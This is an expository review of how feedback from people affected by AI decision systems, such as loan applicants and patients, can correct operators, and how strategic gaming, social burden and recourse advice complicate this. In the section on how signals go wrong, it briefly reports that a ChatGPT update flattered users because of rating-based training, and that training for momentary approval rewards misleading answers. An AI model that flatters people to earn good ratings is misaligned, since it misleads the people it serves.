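# Feedback from the people AI systems affect: can it correct what operator feedback misses, and can it be gamed?

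## Operators, affected people and the signals each can give

AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, whose CV reaches a recruiter, which patients receive extra care and which posts appear at the top of a social media feed. The organisation that runs such a system usually corrects it too, using its own records, tests and idea of what the system is for. The people affected by the system know things the organisation does not. A refused applicant may know that the income on file is two years out of date, and a patient may notice that an automatic summary of an appointment leaves out a drug. Researchers have studied whether such information improves a system more than the organisation could alone, and what goes wrong once people learn that their complaints, ratings or behaviour can turn a decision in their favour.

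An *operator* is an organisation that builds, deploys or runs an AI system and normally decides how to correct it. A *user* interacts with the system directly. An *affected person* is someone whose treatment or prospects depend on the system's output, whether or not they use it. When a recruiter screens CVs with GPT-4, a practice that Stein and Dunlop (2024) mention in *Safe beyond sale*, the recruiter is a user and the job applicant is an affected person but not a user. Both the company that developed the model and the employer using it are operators, and the developer can know which employers bought access without knowing whom they turned away. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, also count the families of chatbot users as affected people.

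European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's AI Act defines a "deployer" as a person, authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority and not for private purposes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The term is narrower than "operator" because it excludes a company that only builds the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which follows the Act's text as consolidated in July 2026, affected persons have a right to a clear explanation from the deployer of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. An explanation does not correct anything by itself, but without one, a rejected loan applicant would struggle to point out what the lender got wrong.

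### The errors a lender cannot see

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, accepts 400 and later observes 20 defaults. Suppose also that 150 of the 600 people it refused would have repaid. The lender has made 170 wrong decisions, or 17% of all applications, but its records show only the 20 defaults, or 5% of the loans it made. Those records would be the same if it had mistakenly refused nobody, or 500 people.

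Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, where the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court that detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. The paper also notes that tests of credit models on approved applicants misstate the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

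More data of the same kind cannot show which predictor is better when the answer depends on hidden outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are visible for a quarter of a population, half of them good and half bad. One predictor always forecasts a good outcome and another always forecasts a bad one, so they perform equally on the visible records. If all the hidden outcomes are good, the average loss over the worst-predicted half of cases is 0.25 for the first predictor and 1 for the second. If they are all bad, the figures swap. The share of hidden outcomes can be large in practice too. In the 2012 data from LendingClub, an American online lending platform, 53,367 of 390,644 applications led to loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. For the other 337,277 applications, nobody observed whether the applicant would have repaid a loan.

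Operators do have ways to check their own refusals. The most direct is to lend to some applicants at random, which the lender Monedo did with 1,967 people in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) reports that 66% of them fell at least three months behind, against 39% of the applicants Monedo had accepted normally. Monedo's ordinary records, which covered only accepted applicants, had therefore made applicants as a whole look safer than they were. The test was expensive, since about 1,300 of the loans went bad.

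A gentler method is to reconsider borderline cases. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African lender whose staff sorted refused applicants into hopeless and marginal. Software picked 325 of the 787 marginal applicants at random for loan officers to approve. The officers, whose pay gave them reason for caution, approved 53% of them, which resulted in 172 loans. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of these loans in full, compared with 76.4% of the 1,405 loans that the same branches had approved normally. So the lender had been turning away people who repaid nearly as often as its regular customers, and the researchers roughly estimated that it made a profit on them. But the officers chose whom to approve, so the 71.5% applies to the most promising marginal applicants, not to refused applicants in general.

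Where credit reports cover the whole market, a cheaper method is to track whether refused applicants repay their other loans, as *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) does. No equivalent record exists for job applicants rejected by a CV filter.

Feedback from affected people is useful only if it adds to what the operator could reasonably find out with these methods. A few informative cases from refused applicants can be worth many ordinary ones. Mansouri hid the repayment records of known loans and then revealed some of them. Given an assumed limit on how far hidden borrowers differ from visible ones, revealing a well-chosen 16% removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's large errors, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. However, people who complain or appeal select themselves, so their cases are not guaranteed to be the informative ones.

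### Costs and goals that the operator does not share

Besides lacking some outcomes, the lender's records leave out harm to applicants. A default appears in its accounts as a loss, but a mistaken refusal costs it some interest that no account records, and the applicant bears the rest of the harm. Karlan and Zinman measured some of that harm by surveying applicants six to twelve months later. Those whom the software had picked for a second look were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work than those whose refusal stood, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the previous month. They also scored somewhat worse on mental health, chiefly stress. Only about half of those picked got the loan, so the effects on actual borrowers were roughly twice as large. None of this was in the lender's files, so the researchers had to send a survey firm to people's homes.

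In other cases the operator has plenty of data but is pursuing a different goal. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that developers typically optimise for predictive accuracy and efficiency, and describes an American healthcare algorithm meant to find the patients with the greatest needs. It used past spending as its measure of need, and so passed over Black patients who should have had support. Checking how accurately the algorithm predicted spending would not have exposed the mistake.

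Social media feeds show the same divergence. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent. Its selection was angrier than the chronological one (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking kept people on the site longer, so it worked by the company's measure. Users' stated wishes are also an imperfect measure. When the researchers built a feed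 from the tweets people said they valued, hostility fell, but the feed may also have tilted further towards views the reader already held.

### What the operator can learn from each channel

A *corrective signal* is information that shows where a system errs or that its goal is wrong, and that someone can use to change the system. Affected people can send one by changing their behaviour, without contacting the operator. If refused loan applicants pay down a credit card and apply again, the lender learns which of its requirements people can meet, but not yet whether those applicants have become better borrowers.

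Reports and appeals are more direct. A report describes a bad experience and is mostly useful when combined with other reports. In an example from Dai and colleagues, many complaints about an AI scribe (software that writes up doctors' appointments) might reveal that it makes mistakes with medicines patients take on a schedule, whereas one doctor's complaint could be a fluke. An appeal asks the operator to reverse a single decision, often by supplying a document that was missing from the file. A successful appeal also gives the lender data its records lack, because an applicant it first refused now has a loan, and the lender will eventually see the outcome.

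Ratings are plentiful, but each one gives the operator little information. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined 32 generative AI products that ask for feedback, and point out that a vote for or against an answer doesn't show which aspect of it the person liked. The design of the interface also affects who can give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes how a person must have used ChatGPT to give feedback through its interface, which excludes affected people who are not users. The paper also describes how the interface encourages quick individual ratings and discourages feedback from groups.

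A vote shows the operator how people would settle a choice and how deeply they disagree, but the operator usually writes the options, and someone has to decide how to combine the answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats any AI decision that affects several people as a problem of combining their preferences, and criticises the usual practice of pooling everyone's ratings for largely sidestepping that problem.

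Affected people can routinely question what a system is for before it exists only if they take part in its design, and they rarely do. Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 AI practitioners for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025). While 58% had involved typical end-users, only 11% had involved affected people who were not users, though 32% said their system affected such people. Most outside involvement came late, in tests of a prototype or an interface. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) finds that outside objections can lead an organisation to abandon a system, but that such cases are hard to count because organisations seldom publish evidence about things they did not build.

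### Three tests of a signal

The same three questions apply to a signal from any channel. Does it carry information the operator lacks (the information test)? Does it express goals the operator does not hold (the goal test)? Does anyone act on it (the action test)? A signal can be useful if it passes only one of the first two tests, but it corrects nothing unless someone acts on it.

The information test is harder to pass than it looks, because all 600 refused applicants want a loan. If they all appeal with nothing but a promise to repay, the lender learns nothing, since a quarter of the appellants would repay, the same share as before. If a fraction *a* of the 150 good applicants (those who would repay) and a fraction *b* of the other 450 appeal, the share of appellants who would repay is 150*a* / (150*a* + 450*b*), which is above a quarter only if *a* exceeds *b*. Suppose 60% of the good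 applicants and 10% of the others appeal. Then 90 of the 135 appellants, or two in three, would repay, and the lender has reason to look at every appeal. But if word gets round that appeals succeed, and half of the 450 start filing them, the share drops to 90 in 315, or 29%. Appeals were informative at first because most of the applicants who would not repay did not file one. They would stay informative if they had to include evidence that only a good applicant can produce.

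The goal test matters because information alone may not change what an operator does. The South African lender stood to gain from finding its mistaken refusals, so information alone could have led it to change. A platform that earns money from the time users spend on it already has surveys of what they want, or could buy them cheaply. More surveys would not change its ranking unless it also changed its aim, or someone made it do so.

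Kallina and colleagues' findings are discouraging on the action test. Of the ten practitioners they interviewed at length, eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven that it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. Nearly half said that getting their organisation to follow the results was a key difficulty. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the bad press. Ten volunteers from one survey cannot show how common these problems are, though they were probably more sympathetic to outside input than most of their profession.

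### Four ways the signal can go wrong

People can change the features that a system observes. A loan applicant who borrows from a cousin to raise their bank balance for a week is gaming the lender's rule, while one who pays off debts has become a better borrower. The two may look alike to the lender on the day of the decision.

People can also misreport what they want or what happened to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues stress that misstating a preference to sway a shared system comes at other people's expense. They therefore look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by misstating their preferences.

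An organised campaign is harder to judge, because every contribution to it may be genuine. Baumann proposes ways for users of a music streaming service to coordinate so that it recommends emerging artists more often. A group with worse motives could use the same methods.

Finally, the AI system may influence the people who rate it, even when they all answer honestly. *RLHS* (2025) describes how training a model to earn good ratings in the moment rewards answers that leave users with unrealistically high expectations. Frik and colleagues recount that OpenAI said in 2025 that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and that one cause was a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

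## Theory of people who change their behaviour to suit a decision rule

The number of books in a child's home correlates with how well the child does at school, so a school could use it to predict performance. Once parents found out, they could buy books nobody reads, and the number would stop predicting how well their children do. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) used this example to introduce a theory of decision rules whose subjects know the rule and can adapt to it, though adapting takes money or effort. Later researchers have used the theory to work out how gaming harms an operator, how the operator's defences affect everyone else, and when the operator can learn from the way people adapt.

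### The operator moves first

Hardt and colleagues describe a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The operator publishes a rule *f* that accepts or refuses each person based on their features *x*, such as income or existing debts. Each person then decides whether to change those features to *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). The operator wants to judge people by their original features, because in this model changing them doesn't make anyone more deserving. It knows the costs, so it can predict how people would respond to any rule and take that into account when choosing one.

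If acceptance is worth 1 to a person and refusal 0, someone with features *x* will present the features

Δ(*x*) = the *y* that maximises *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

People find the least costly change that would get them accepted, and make it if it costs no more than acceptance is worth. Otherwise they stay as they are. The scale from 0 to 1 comes from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). Hardt and colleagues score a refusal as −1 instead of 0, so people in their version will accept a cost of almost 2.

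Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose true credit score is at least 600. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising their score costs 0.02 per point, so nobody will raise it by more than 50 points. If the lender sets the bar at 600, anyone with a true score of 550 or more can reach it, so the lender approves people it did not want. If it sets the bar at 650, only people with true scores of 600 or more will reach it, so its decisions are accurate. But people with true scores from 600 to 649 must now pay for a loan they already deserved. Someone at 649 pays 0.02, and someone at 600 pays 1, the full value of the loan to them.

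Hardt and colleagues proved that an operator can do something similar with many features at once if costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a change is a number that depends only on the new features minus a number that depends only on the original ones, or zero if the difference is negative. Their algorithm then uses ordinary labelled examples to get as close as the operator likes to the best achievable accuracy. For costs in general, no efficient method can even approximate the best rule unless P = NP. They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right. Spam is an easy case, though, because nobody objects if the rule makes things harder for spammers.

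### Who pays for a robust rule

To see what the lender's defence costs applicants, suppose there are two applicants at every score from 550 to 649.

| Approval bar | Undeserving people approved | Deserving people who must pay | Total they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 625 | 50 | 50 | 13 |
| 650 | 0 | 100 | 51 |

In this example, applicants as a whole spend 51 on extra points whichever bar the lender picks. Raising the bar therefore doesn't reduce gaming, but shifts the spending from people who didn't deserve a loan to people who did.

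Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the least effort or money a person would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over everyone who deserves acceptance. They proved that as the operator raises its acceptance threshold above the level it would use if nobody gamed, its accuracy rises and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any gain in accuracy over that starting level therefore adds to the burden. The proof assumes that people must spend more the further they raise their apparent chance of a good outcome, and that they can lower it without spending anything.

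They argue that operators should usually settle between the two extremes. A bar of 625, for example, removes half of the lender's mistakes for about a quarter of the full burden, because the deserving people who fall below it are at most 25 points short. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets an operator choose how to trade mistakes against burden. But a lender has little reason to pick 625, because its accounts include neither the 51 that applicants spend nor the harm from mistaken refusals.

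Researchers measure the burden differently. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the effort that qualified people actually make, while Milli and colleagues also count the effort that those who give up would have needed. The two measures agree at a bar of 650. At 700, someone with a true score of 600 would need an effort of 2 and gives up. The 2020 measure adds nothing for this person, even though the rule has shut them out. Milli and colleagues' measure adds 2, so it is better for anyone who cares about wrongful refusals.

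The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues found, in 301,536 American credit scores, that among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. When a lender raises its threshold, creditworthy black applicants therefore have to raise their scores by more than creditworthy white applicants do, and this difference grows as the threshold rises. The scores and repayments are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to gain each point and did not observe anyone gaming.

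*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a second kind of inequality, which arises when adapting costs one group more than another. Its example is the American SAT, where richer pupils can pay for test preparation and sit the exam several times. In the lending example, suppose that each extra point costs group A 0.02 and group B 0.04, so that members of B can afford only 25 points. A bar of 650 would sort group A perfectly and a bar of 625 would sort group B perfectly, but lenders can rarely set separate bars for groups such as races or sexes. If the lender compromises on 640, it approves undeserving members of A with true scores of 590 to 599 and refuses deserving members of B with true scores of 600 to 614. Hu and colleagues proved that any sensible compromise makes these two kinds of error and no others, even when the operator knows everybody's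 costs.

Subsidising group B to fix this could leave both groups worse off. Hu and colleagues found such cases, and the lending example can produce one. Suppose the lender had set the bar at 625 because it strongly wanted to keep good customers. It then pays half of group B's costs, which lets it raise the bar to 650 without turning any deserving person away. A member of B with a score of 630 now pays 0.40 instead of nothing, and one with 610 pays 0.80 instead of 0.60. Members of A either pay more as well or lose loans they didn't deserve. Only the lender gains, and only if the bad loans it avoids would have cost more than the subsidy.

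### Telling gaming from improvement

All of these models assume that changing a person's features doesn't change their actual outcome, which leaves out the applicant who pays off debts. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) define a response to a rule as improvement if it causes a better outcome, and as gaming if it changes only the prediction. To judge a whole rule, they compare the average outcome before and after people respond to it. If the average rises, the rule encourages improvement.

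Their running example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases, but rewarding contributions produces better engineers only in the first.

Miller and colleagues proved that nobody can reliably design rules that encourage improvement without working out what causes what. Suppose a method always finds such a rule when one exists and otherwise reports failure. We could run it on the company's data, specifying that applicants can directly change only their contributions. The method must find a rule if contributions cause skill, and must report failure if skill causes contributions, because then no rule can work. Its output therefore shows which causes which, and repeating the exercise for every linked pair of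 variables would reveal the whole causal structure. Ordinary records are not in general enough to determine that structure, so the method must have used causal knowledge from somewhere else.

The proof's one assumption is that, wherever a causal link exists, some change to the cause raises the average outcome. This fails if, for example, the same change helps half of people and hurts the other half equally. The theorem doesn't make good rules impossible. Miller and colleagues describe their results as "not hardness results per se", since operators can run experiments. But an operator can't replace those experiments with more records of the kind it already has.

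Knowing which features are causes isn't enough to predict whether a decision rule will lead people to improve. A score on a coding test doesn't make anyone a better programmer, but if practising is the easiest way to raise it, a rule that uses only the score will still lead people to become better programmers. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which raising a symptom together with its cause takes less effort than raising the symptom alone. They also extend their theorem to show that satisfying the assumption about cost functions in the social-burden proof requires causal knowledge.

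"Gaming" describes only what happens to the outcome, though it sounds like an accusation. The applicant with a true score of 620 who buys 30 points to clear a bar of 650 is gaming by this definition, even though this leads the lender to the right decision. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the label usually reflects the operator's point of view, and cite work arguing that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exert some control over a rule.

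### How adaptation can inform the operator

Causal knowledge can come from changing something and watching what happens, so people who adapt to a decision rule are in effect running experiments for the operator, even unintentionally. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) shows when the operator can learn from them.

In the model, a person's outcome is a weighted sum of *d* features plus some noise. The operator doesn't know the true weights, some of which are zero, so changing those features doesn't affect the outcome. The operator publishes its best guess at the weights. People then arrive one at a time, each with a budget, and spend it on whichever feature raises their score under the published weights most per unit of budget. The operator sees each person's changed features and true outcome. After each batch of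 people, it refits its weights to all the data so far by least squares, the standard method that minimises the squared errors.

Bechavod and colleagues illustrate this with a university that has noticed that applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents drive both predict success. Suppose that only grades matter, but that cars and grades, each scored out of ten, have always matched exactly. Any weighted average of the two then fits past records perfectly, and the university happens to publish a formula that weights them equally. Applicants respond by renting cars that score two points higher than their own, so the formula predicts one point more success than they achieve. When the university refits the formula, only a weight of 1 on grades and 0 on cars fits both the old and new records. Without the rentals, no amount of extra data would have shown which of the two mattered.

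The researchers proved that the operator's estimates become accurate for every feature that enough people have changed. If the batches are large, quadrupling the number of people roughly halves the possible error. However, the operator may never learn the weight of a feature that nobody changes, so its formula can stay wrong. In one of their examples, two features have true weights of 1 and 2, and everyone starts with zero of both. The first formula favours the first feature, so everyone invests in it. The operator correctly learns that this feature's weight is 1 but has no evidence about the other. It follows the common convention of choosing the smallest weights that fit the data, which gives the second feature a weight of 0. Nobody then has a reason to invest in the second feature, even though it is more valuable.

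Their remedy is to put a large weight on a feature that nobody has tried to change yet. After at most *d* batches, people have tried changing every feature, and the operator can recover all the true weights. However, each batch of applicants may face a formula that relies heavily on a feature of unknown worth. Some applicants will spend money improving a useless feature, and the operator will learn from the results that it is useless.

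Several assumptions limit how far this result applies to real systems. Outcomes must depend linearly on features, and changing one feature must not change the others. The changes must also be real. If pupils forge their grades, the university will see grades rise without any effect on success and may conclude that grades don't matter. The most awkward assumption is that the operator sees the outcome for everyone, whereas a lender would see outcomes only for people whose efforts got them a loan.

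Within those limits, the operator can learn things from adaptation that its ordinary records lack, but not whether it is pursuing the right goal. The university can learn from applicants who rent cars that cars don't predict success, but not that it has chosen the wrong measure of success.

### When people can choose to improve

Recent models let people choose between gaming and improving, which changes the case for a strict rule. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) assumes that gaming costs less than improvement but raises a score by a smaller, uncertain amount. In its simulations, gaming costs 0.2, improvement costs 0.3 and acceptance is worth 1. Someone just below the bar needs only a small boost, and will game as long as gaming fails less than one time in ten, because the 0.1 difference in cost then outweighs the risk. Someone further down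 needs a bigger boost and chooses to improve, and someone too far down does nothing. If improvement costs too much, nobody chooses it.

They proved that, under certain conditions, a firm that anticipates how people will respond to its rule sets a higher bar than one that doesn't, and that unqualified people then game less. If improving is easy enough, both qualified and unqualified people also improve more. So a bar of 650 may do some good beyond protecting the lender. An applicant at 590 who could have faked 10 points, but not 60, might pay off debts instead. But qualified people game more under the higher bar, so the burden on them remains.

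Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also found that if a firm lowers its acceptance threshold for a disadvantaged group to meet a fairness rule requiring equal acceptance rates, more of the group's members can get in by gaming and fewer have a reason to improve. In the simulations, this happened mainly when the firm ignored how people would respond.

The simulations used real American credit-score distributions, but the responses were invented and seem too large. The researchers cite evidence that genuine improvement raises a credit score by 45 to 85 points, which is 8 to 15% of the usual American range of 300 to 850. In the simulation, improvement raises an unqualified person's score by 45 to 85% of the range. The results might point in the same direction with a more realistic figure, but the amount of improvement can't be treated as a forecast. The simulations also departed from the theorem when most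 applicants started out unqualified. In those cases, the firm that anticipated their responses set a lower threshold rather than the higher one the theorem predicts.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites a condition from earlier work that helps explain the optimistic result. A rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving raises a person's score more per unit of effort than every way of gaming does. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's numbers easily meet this condition, since improvement raises an unqualified person's score by about 0.65 for 0.3 units of effort, while gaming raises it by about 0.26 for 0.2. In practice, there may be no such way to improve.

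Delay also discourages people from improving. Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, model people whose efforts take effect gradually and who value a later acceptance less. They measure how well a person's skills match the operator's ideal on a scale up to 1. With a medium effort (0.5), someone who starts at 0.8 passes a threshold of 0.9 in the second round, while someone who starts at 0.5 passes it in the fourth. The people with most to gain from improving therefore wait longest to be accepted, so a quick way to game the rule will tempt them more.

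*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) makes the simpler assumption that a person who changes their features takes on the prospects of people who already had the new ones. An applicant who climbs from 590 to 620 is then as likely to repay as anyone else at 620. If people can only game, the best bar is the original bar plus the largest climb that anyone would find worthwhile, which in the lending example is 600 + 1/0.02 = 650. If climbing also makes people better borrowers, the best bar is somewhere from 600 to 650. It may still be above 600 because people stop climbing as soon as they reach the bar, and the lender would rather they stopped higher.

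Shrivastava and colleagues also advise operators who can't tell how outcomes respond to choose the fully robust bar, because they proved that it leads to no more mistakes than the naive one under their assumptions. The advice is based only on the operator's mistakes and leaves out the 51 that deserving applicants pay. The proof also applies to ideal rules, and in the researchers' simulations with law-school data, a trained rule that allowed for gaming but not for improvement erred in 30% of cases, against 5% for the naive rule. A method that allowed for both did best on four of the five datasets. On data about home-equity borrowers, for example, it erred in 22% of cases, against 33% for the gaming-only rule and 39% for the naive one.

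Nobody in those datasets changed their behaviour, though. The researchers drew the new outcomes from a model fitted to the old records, so the tests rely on the assumption that improving people's features improves their prospects. Miller and colleagues warned that ordinary records can't establish this. For example, an applicant who uses a cousin's money to raise their score from 590 to 620 is no more likely to repay than before.

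### Costs, secrecy and people who do not respond

The bar of 650 works only if each point costs applicants 0.02. If a point costs 0.01, everyone from 550 up can reach 650, so the lender approves the same undeserving people as before, while deserving applicants below 650 still bear the cost of raising their scores. If a point costs 0.04, the lender refuses deserving applicants with scores of 600 to 624. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that an operator can still learn a good rule without knowing which changes people can make, as long as it knows a set of possibilities that includes the true one. Costs may also change over time. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) considers operators whose present decisions affect the future cost of gaming, for instance because lax oversight makes gaming easier. Answering such questions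 requires data on real behaviour, which researchers have begun to gather, notably in a field experiment in Kenya.

Hardt and colleagues doubted that an operator could solve the problem by keeping its rule secret, since rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions. Secrecy can also make the operator's decisions less accurate, because people have to guess the rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes a measure of this loss called the price of opacity. For example, if the lender hides its bar of 650, a deserving applicant at 620 who believes the bar is still 600 will do nothing and be turned away. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) relays the related point that when people are unsure of the rule, the operator becomes unsure how they will respond.

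People who know the rule may still not respond as the formula predicts. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, modelled people who misjudge how much each feature counts and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. Their user studies supported the idea that people have such biases. These mistakes can leave the firm better or worse off than perfectly rational gaming would.

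Raising the bar to allow for gaming can hurt applicants. With a bar of 650, the lender is accurate only if every deserving person below the bar buys the points they need. Suppose a fifth of the 100 people with true scores of 600 to 649 don't know how to do so, or think it dishonest. The lender then unknowingly turns away 20 good borrowers. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the bar gradually while people learn how the rule works, as self-published romance novelists learned to game Amazon's book recommendations by swapping tips in private chat groups. A lender could also tell the people it refuses what they would need to change, which researchers call recourse.

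## Theory of telling refused people how to get a different decision

A lender can tell refused applicants what to change, for example that they would get a loan if they paid off $2,250 of debt. This helps applicants who don't know the lender's rule, but it may also show them how to game it. Their responses then become part of the data the lender uses to correct the rule.

### Computing the advice

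Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features within their control. Later papers also use the word for the advice itself. Finding that advice is an optimisation problem. If *x* stands for a person's current features and *a* for the changes they make, the operator must

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve, with *a* in *A*(*x*).

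Here *f* is the decision rule and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes open to that person, which excludes becoming younger, giving up a doctorate or holding half a credit card. For linear rules, Ustun and colleagues' software takes under a tenth of a second to find the easiest change that would reverse a refusal, or to prove that none exists. It can also list alternatives. In a made-up example, a refused borrower could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce their debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. American lenders must already notify people of the main reason for refusing them credit, and the researchers suggest adding such a list to the notice.

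With recourse, the operator looks only for the easiest change that would reverse the decision, which is almost the same calculation that people in strategic classification do for themselves. Suppose a lender's rule adds 10 points for each credit card and 10 points for each $1,000 of debt repaid. Someone who is 20 points short could repay $2,000, or open two cards and never use them. Opening the cards is easier, so the lender would be advising people to game its own rule.

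### How the advice stops working

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, use dummy card accounts like these to explain how recourse can undermine itself. Suppose a lender judges applicants only by how many cards they hold. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 hold at least three cards, and 360 of them (90%) would repay a loan. Of the other 600 applicants, 300 (50%) would repay. The lender approves any group in which at least 80% would repay, so it approves people with at least three cards and advises everyone else to get three. Extra cards don't make anyone more likely to repay, so only half of those who follow the advice will repay.

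| Refused applicants who follow the advice | People with three cards | Those who repay | Decision after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 360 (90%) | Approve |
| 100 | 500 | 410 (82%) | Approve |
| 200 | 600 | 460 (77%) | Refuse |

If 200 people follow the advice, the lender lends to them as promised, and 100 default. The lender then retrains its model on the results and starts refusing people with three cards. Anyone still collecting cards has wasted their effort. People who held three cards all along are refused too, although nine in ten of them would repay. The advice would have kept working if no more than 133 people had followed it.

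The lender does learn from the defaults that cards don't cause repayment, much as the university learned from the rented cars in Bechavod and colleagues' example. Here, though, the lender itself prompted the experiment, and some of its borrowers defaulted. Advice to pay off debts might have prevented those defaults. If people who followed it became as reliable as others with low debts, any number of them could do so and low debt would still predict repayment.

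### Advice that survives retraining

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, work out when advice still holds after people follow it and the model is retrained. They call advice performatively valid if the retrained model still accepts everyone whose features the old model would have accepted, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They assume that the operator always fits the best possible model and keeps the same threshold.

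Advice is sure to pass this test if an operator who knows a person's new features could not predict their outcome any better by also knowing that they acted on advice. The card advice fails because 90% of people who already had three cards repay, compared with 50% of those who got them on the lender's advice.

König and colleagues proved that if no hidden factor influences several variables, only two things can break this condition. One is advice to change an effect of the outcome instead of a cause. In their example, a company hires software engineers using a model that rewards master's degrees and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes people better engineers, whereas GitHub activity results from being a good engineer. Applicants can inflate their activity with tools that post updates automatically every day, and if many do, a retrained model will stop rewarding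 it.

The other is a decision or recommendation that depends on an effect, even if the advice concerns only causes. Suppose that people who work well on their own make better engineers, but the company can't observe this trait. Of the applicants with a degree, 55% are qualified, and all are active on GitHub. Of those without one, 45% are qualified, and only the qualified ones are active. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity and advises them to get a degree. The degree does help, but the rejected applicants are the people who work least well on their own, and only 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

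Advice about causes still works under either of two more assumptions. One is that the hidden influences change before the person reapplies, as a patient's mood changes from day to day. The other is that the person's old and new features give the same information about those influences, which happens, for example, when hidden factors are just added to the observed ones. If neither assumption holds, an operator can guarantee its advice only by using a model that leaves out effects, which may be less accurate.

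The researchers also simulated three kinds of advice. Ordinary recourse solves the problem given above. Causal recourse accounts for how one change causes others, but still aims at approval. Improvement-focused recourse replaces the condition *f*(*x* + *a*) = approve with a requirement that the person's chance of a good outcome after the change be high enough. A third of the data for retraining came from people who had followed the advice. In a test based on college records, the share of followers whom the model accepted fell by nearly 80% after retraining for the first two kinds. The share did not change for improvement-focused advice, either in this test or in five artificial settings. However, the researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so the first two methods were bound to recommend gaming. They also simulated the students' responses, using an assumed causal graph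 (a map of which variables affect which).

### Retraining until the rule settles

A lender that keeps retraining may never settle on a rule. Suppose the lender in the card example could see every applicant's outcome and retrained each time on only the latest applicants. When it stopped rewarding cards, nobody would open them just to get approved, so cards would predict repayment again. The lender would then reward them again, and the cycle would restart. A rule is stable if the lender would choose it again after seeing how people responded to it.

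Avasarala and colleagues study how to reach such a rule when features affect one another, as when education raises income and income raises savings. The lender gives each applicant a score, using a weight for each feature, and recommends the action that raises the score most after subtracting its cost. With quadratic costs, this action is

*a*\* = (κ/2) *C*⁻¹*Gw*,

where *w* holds the weights, *G* adds up the direct and indirect effects of each change, *C* describes the costs and κ measures how strongly people respond. A person's own features don't appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice. The advice also still aims at the score and not at repayment. Any protection against gaming has to come from retraining, when the lender sees how outcomes have changed and adjusts its weights.

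The researchers proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable rule if people respond weakly enough. The response must be weaker still if changes are easy to make or if causal links magnify them. They also proved that, under these conditions, the stable rule is close to the best one available, and the largest possible gap between the two grows in proportion to κ.

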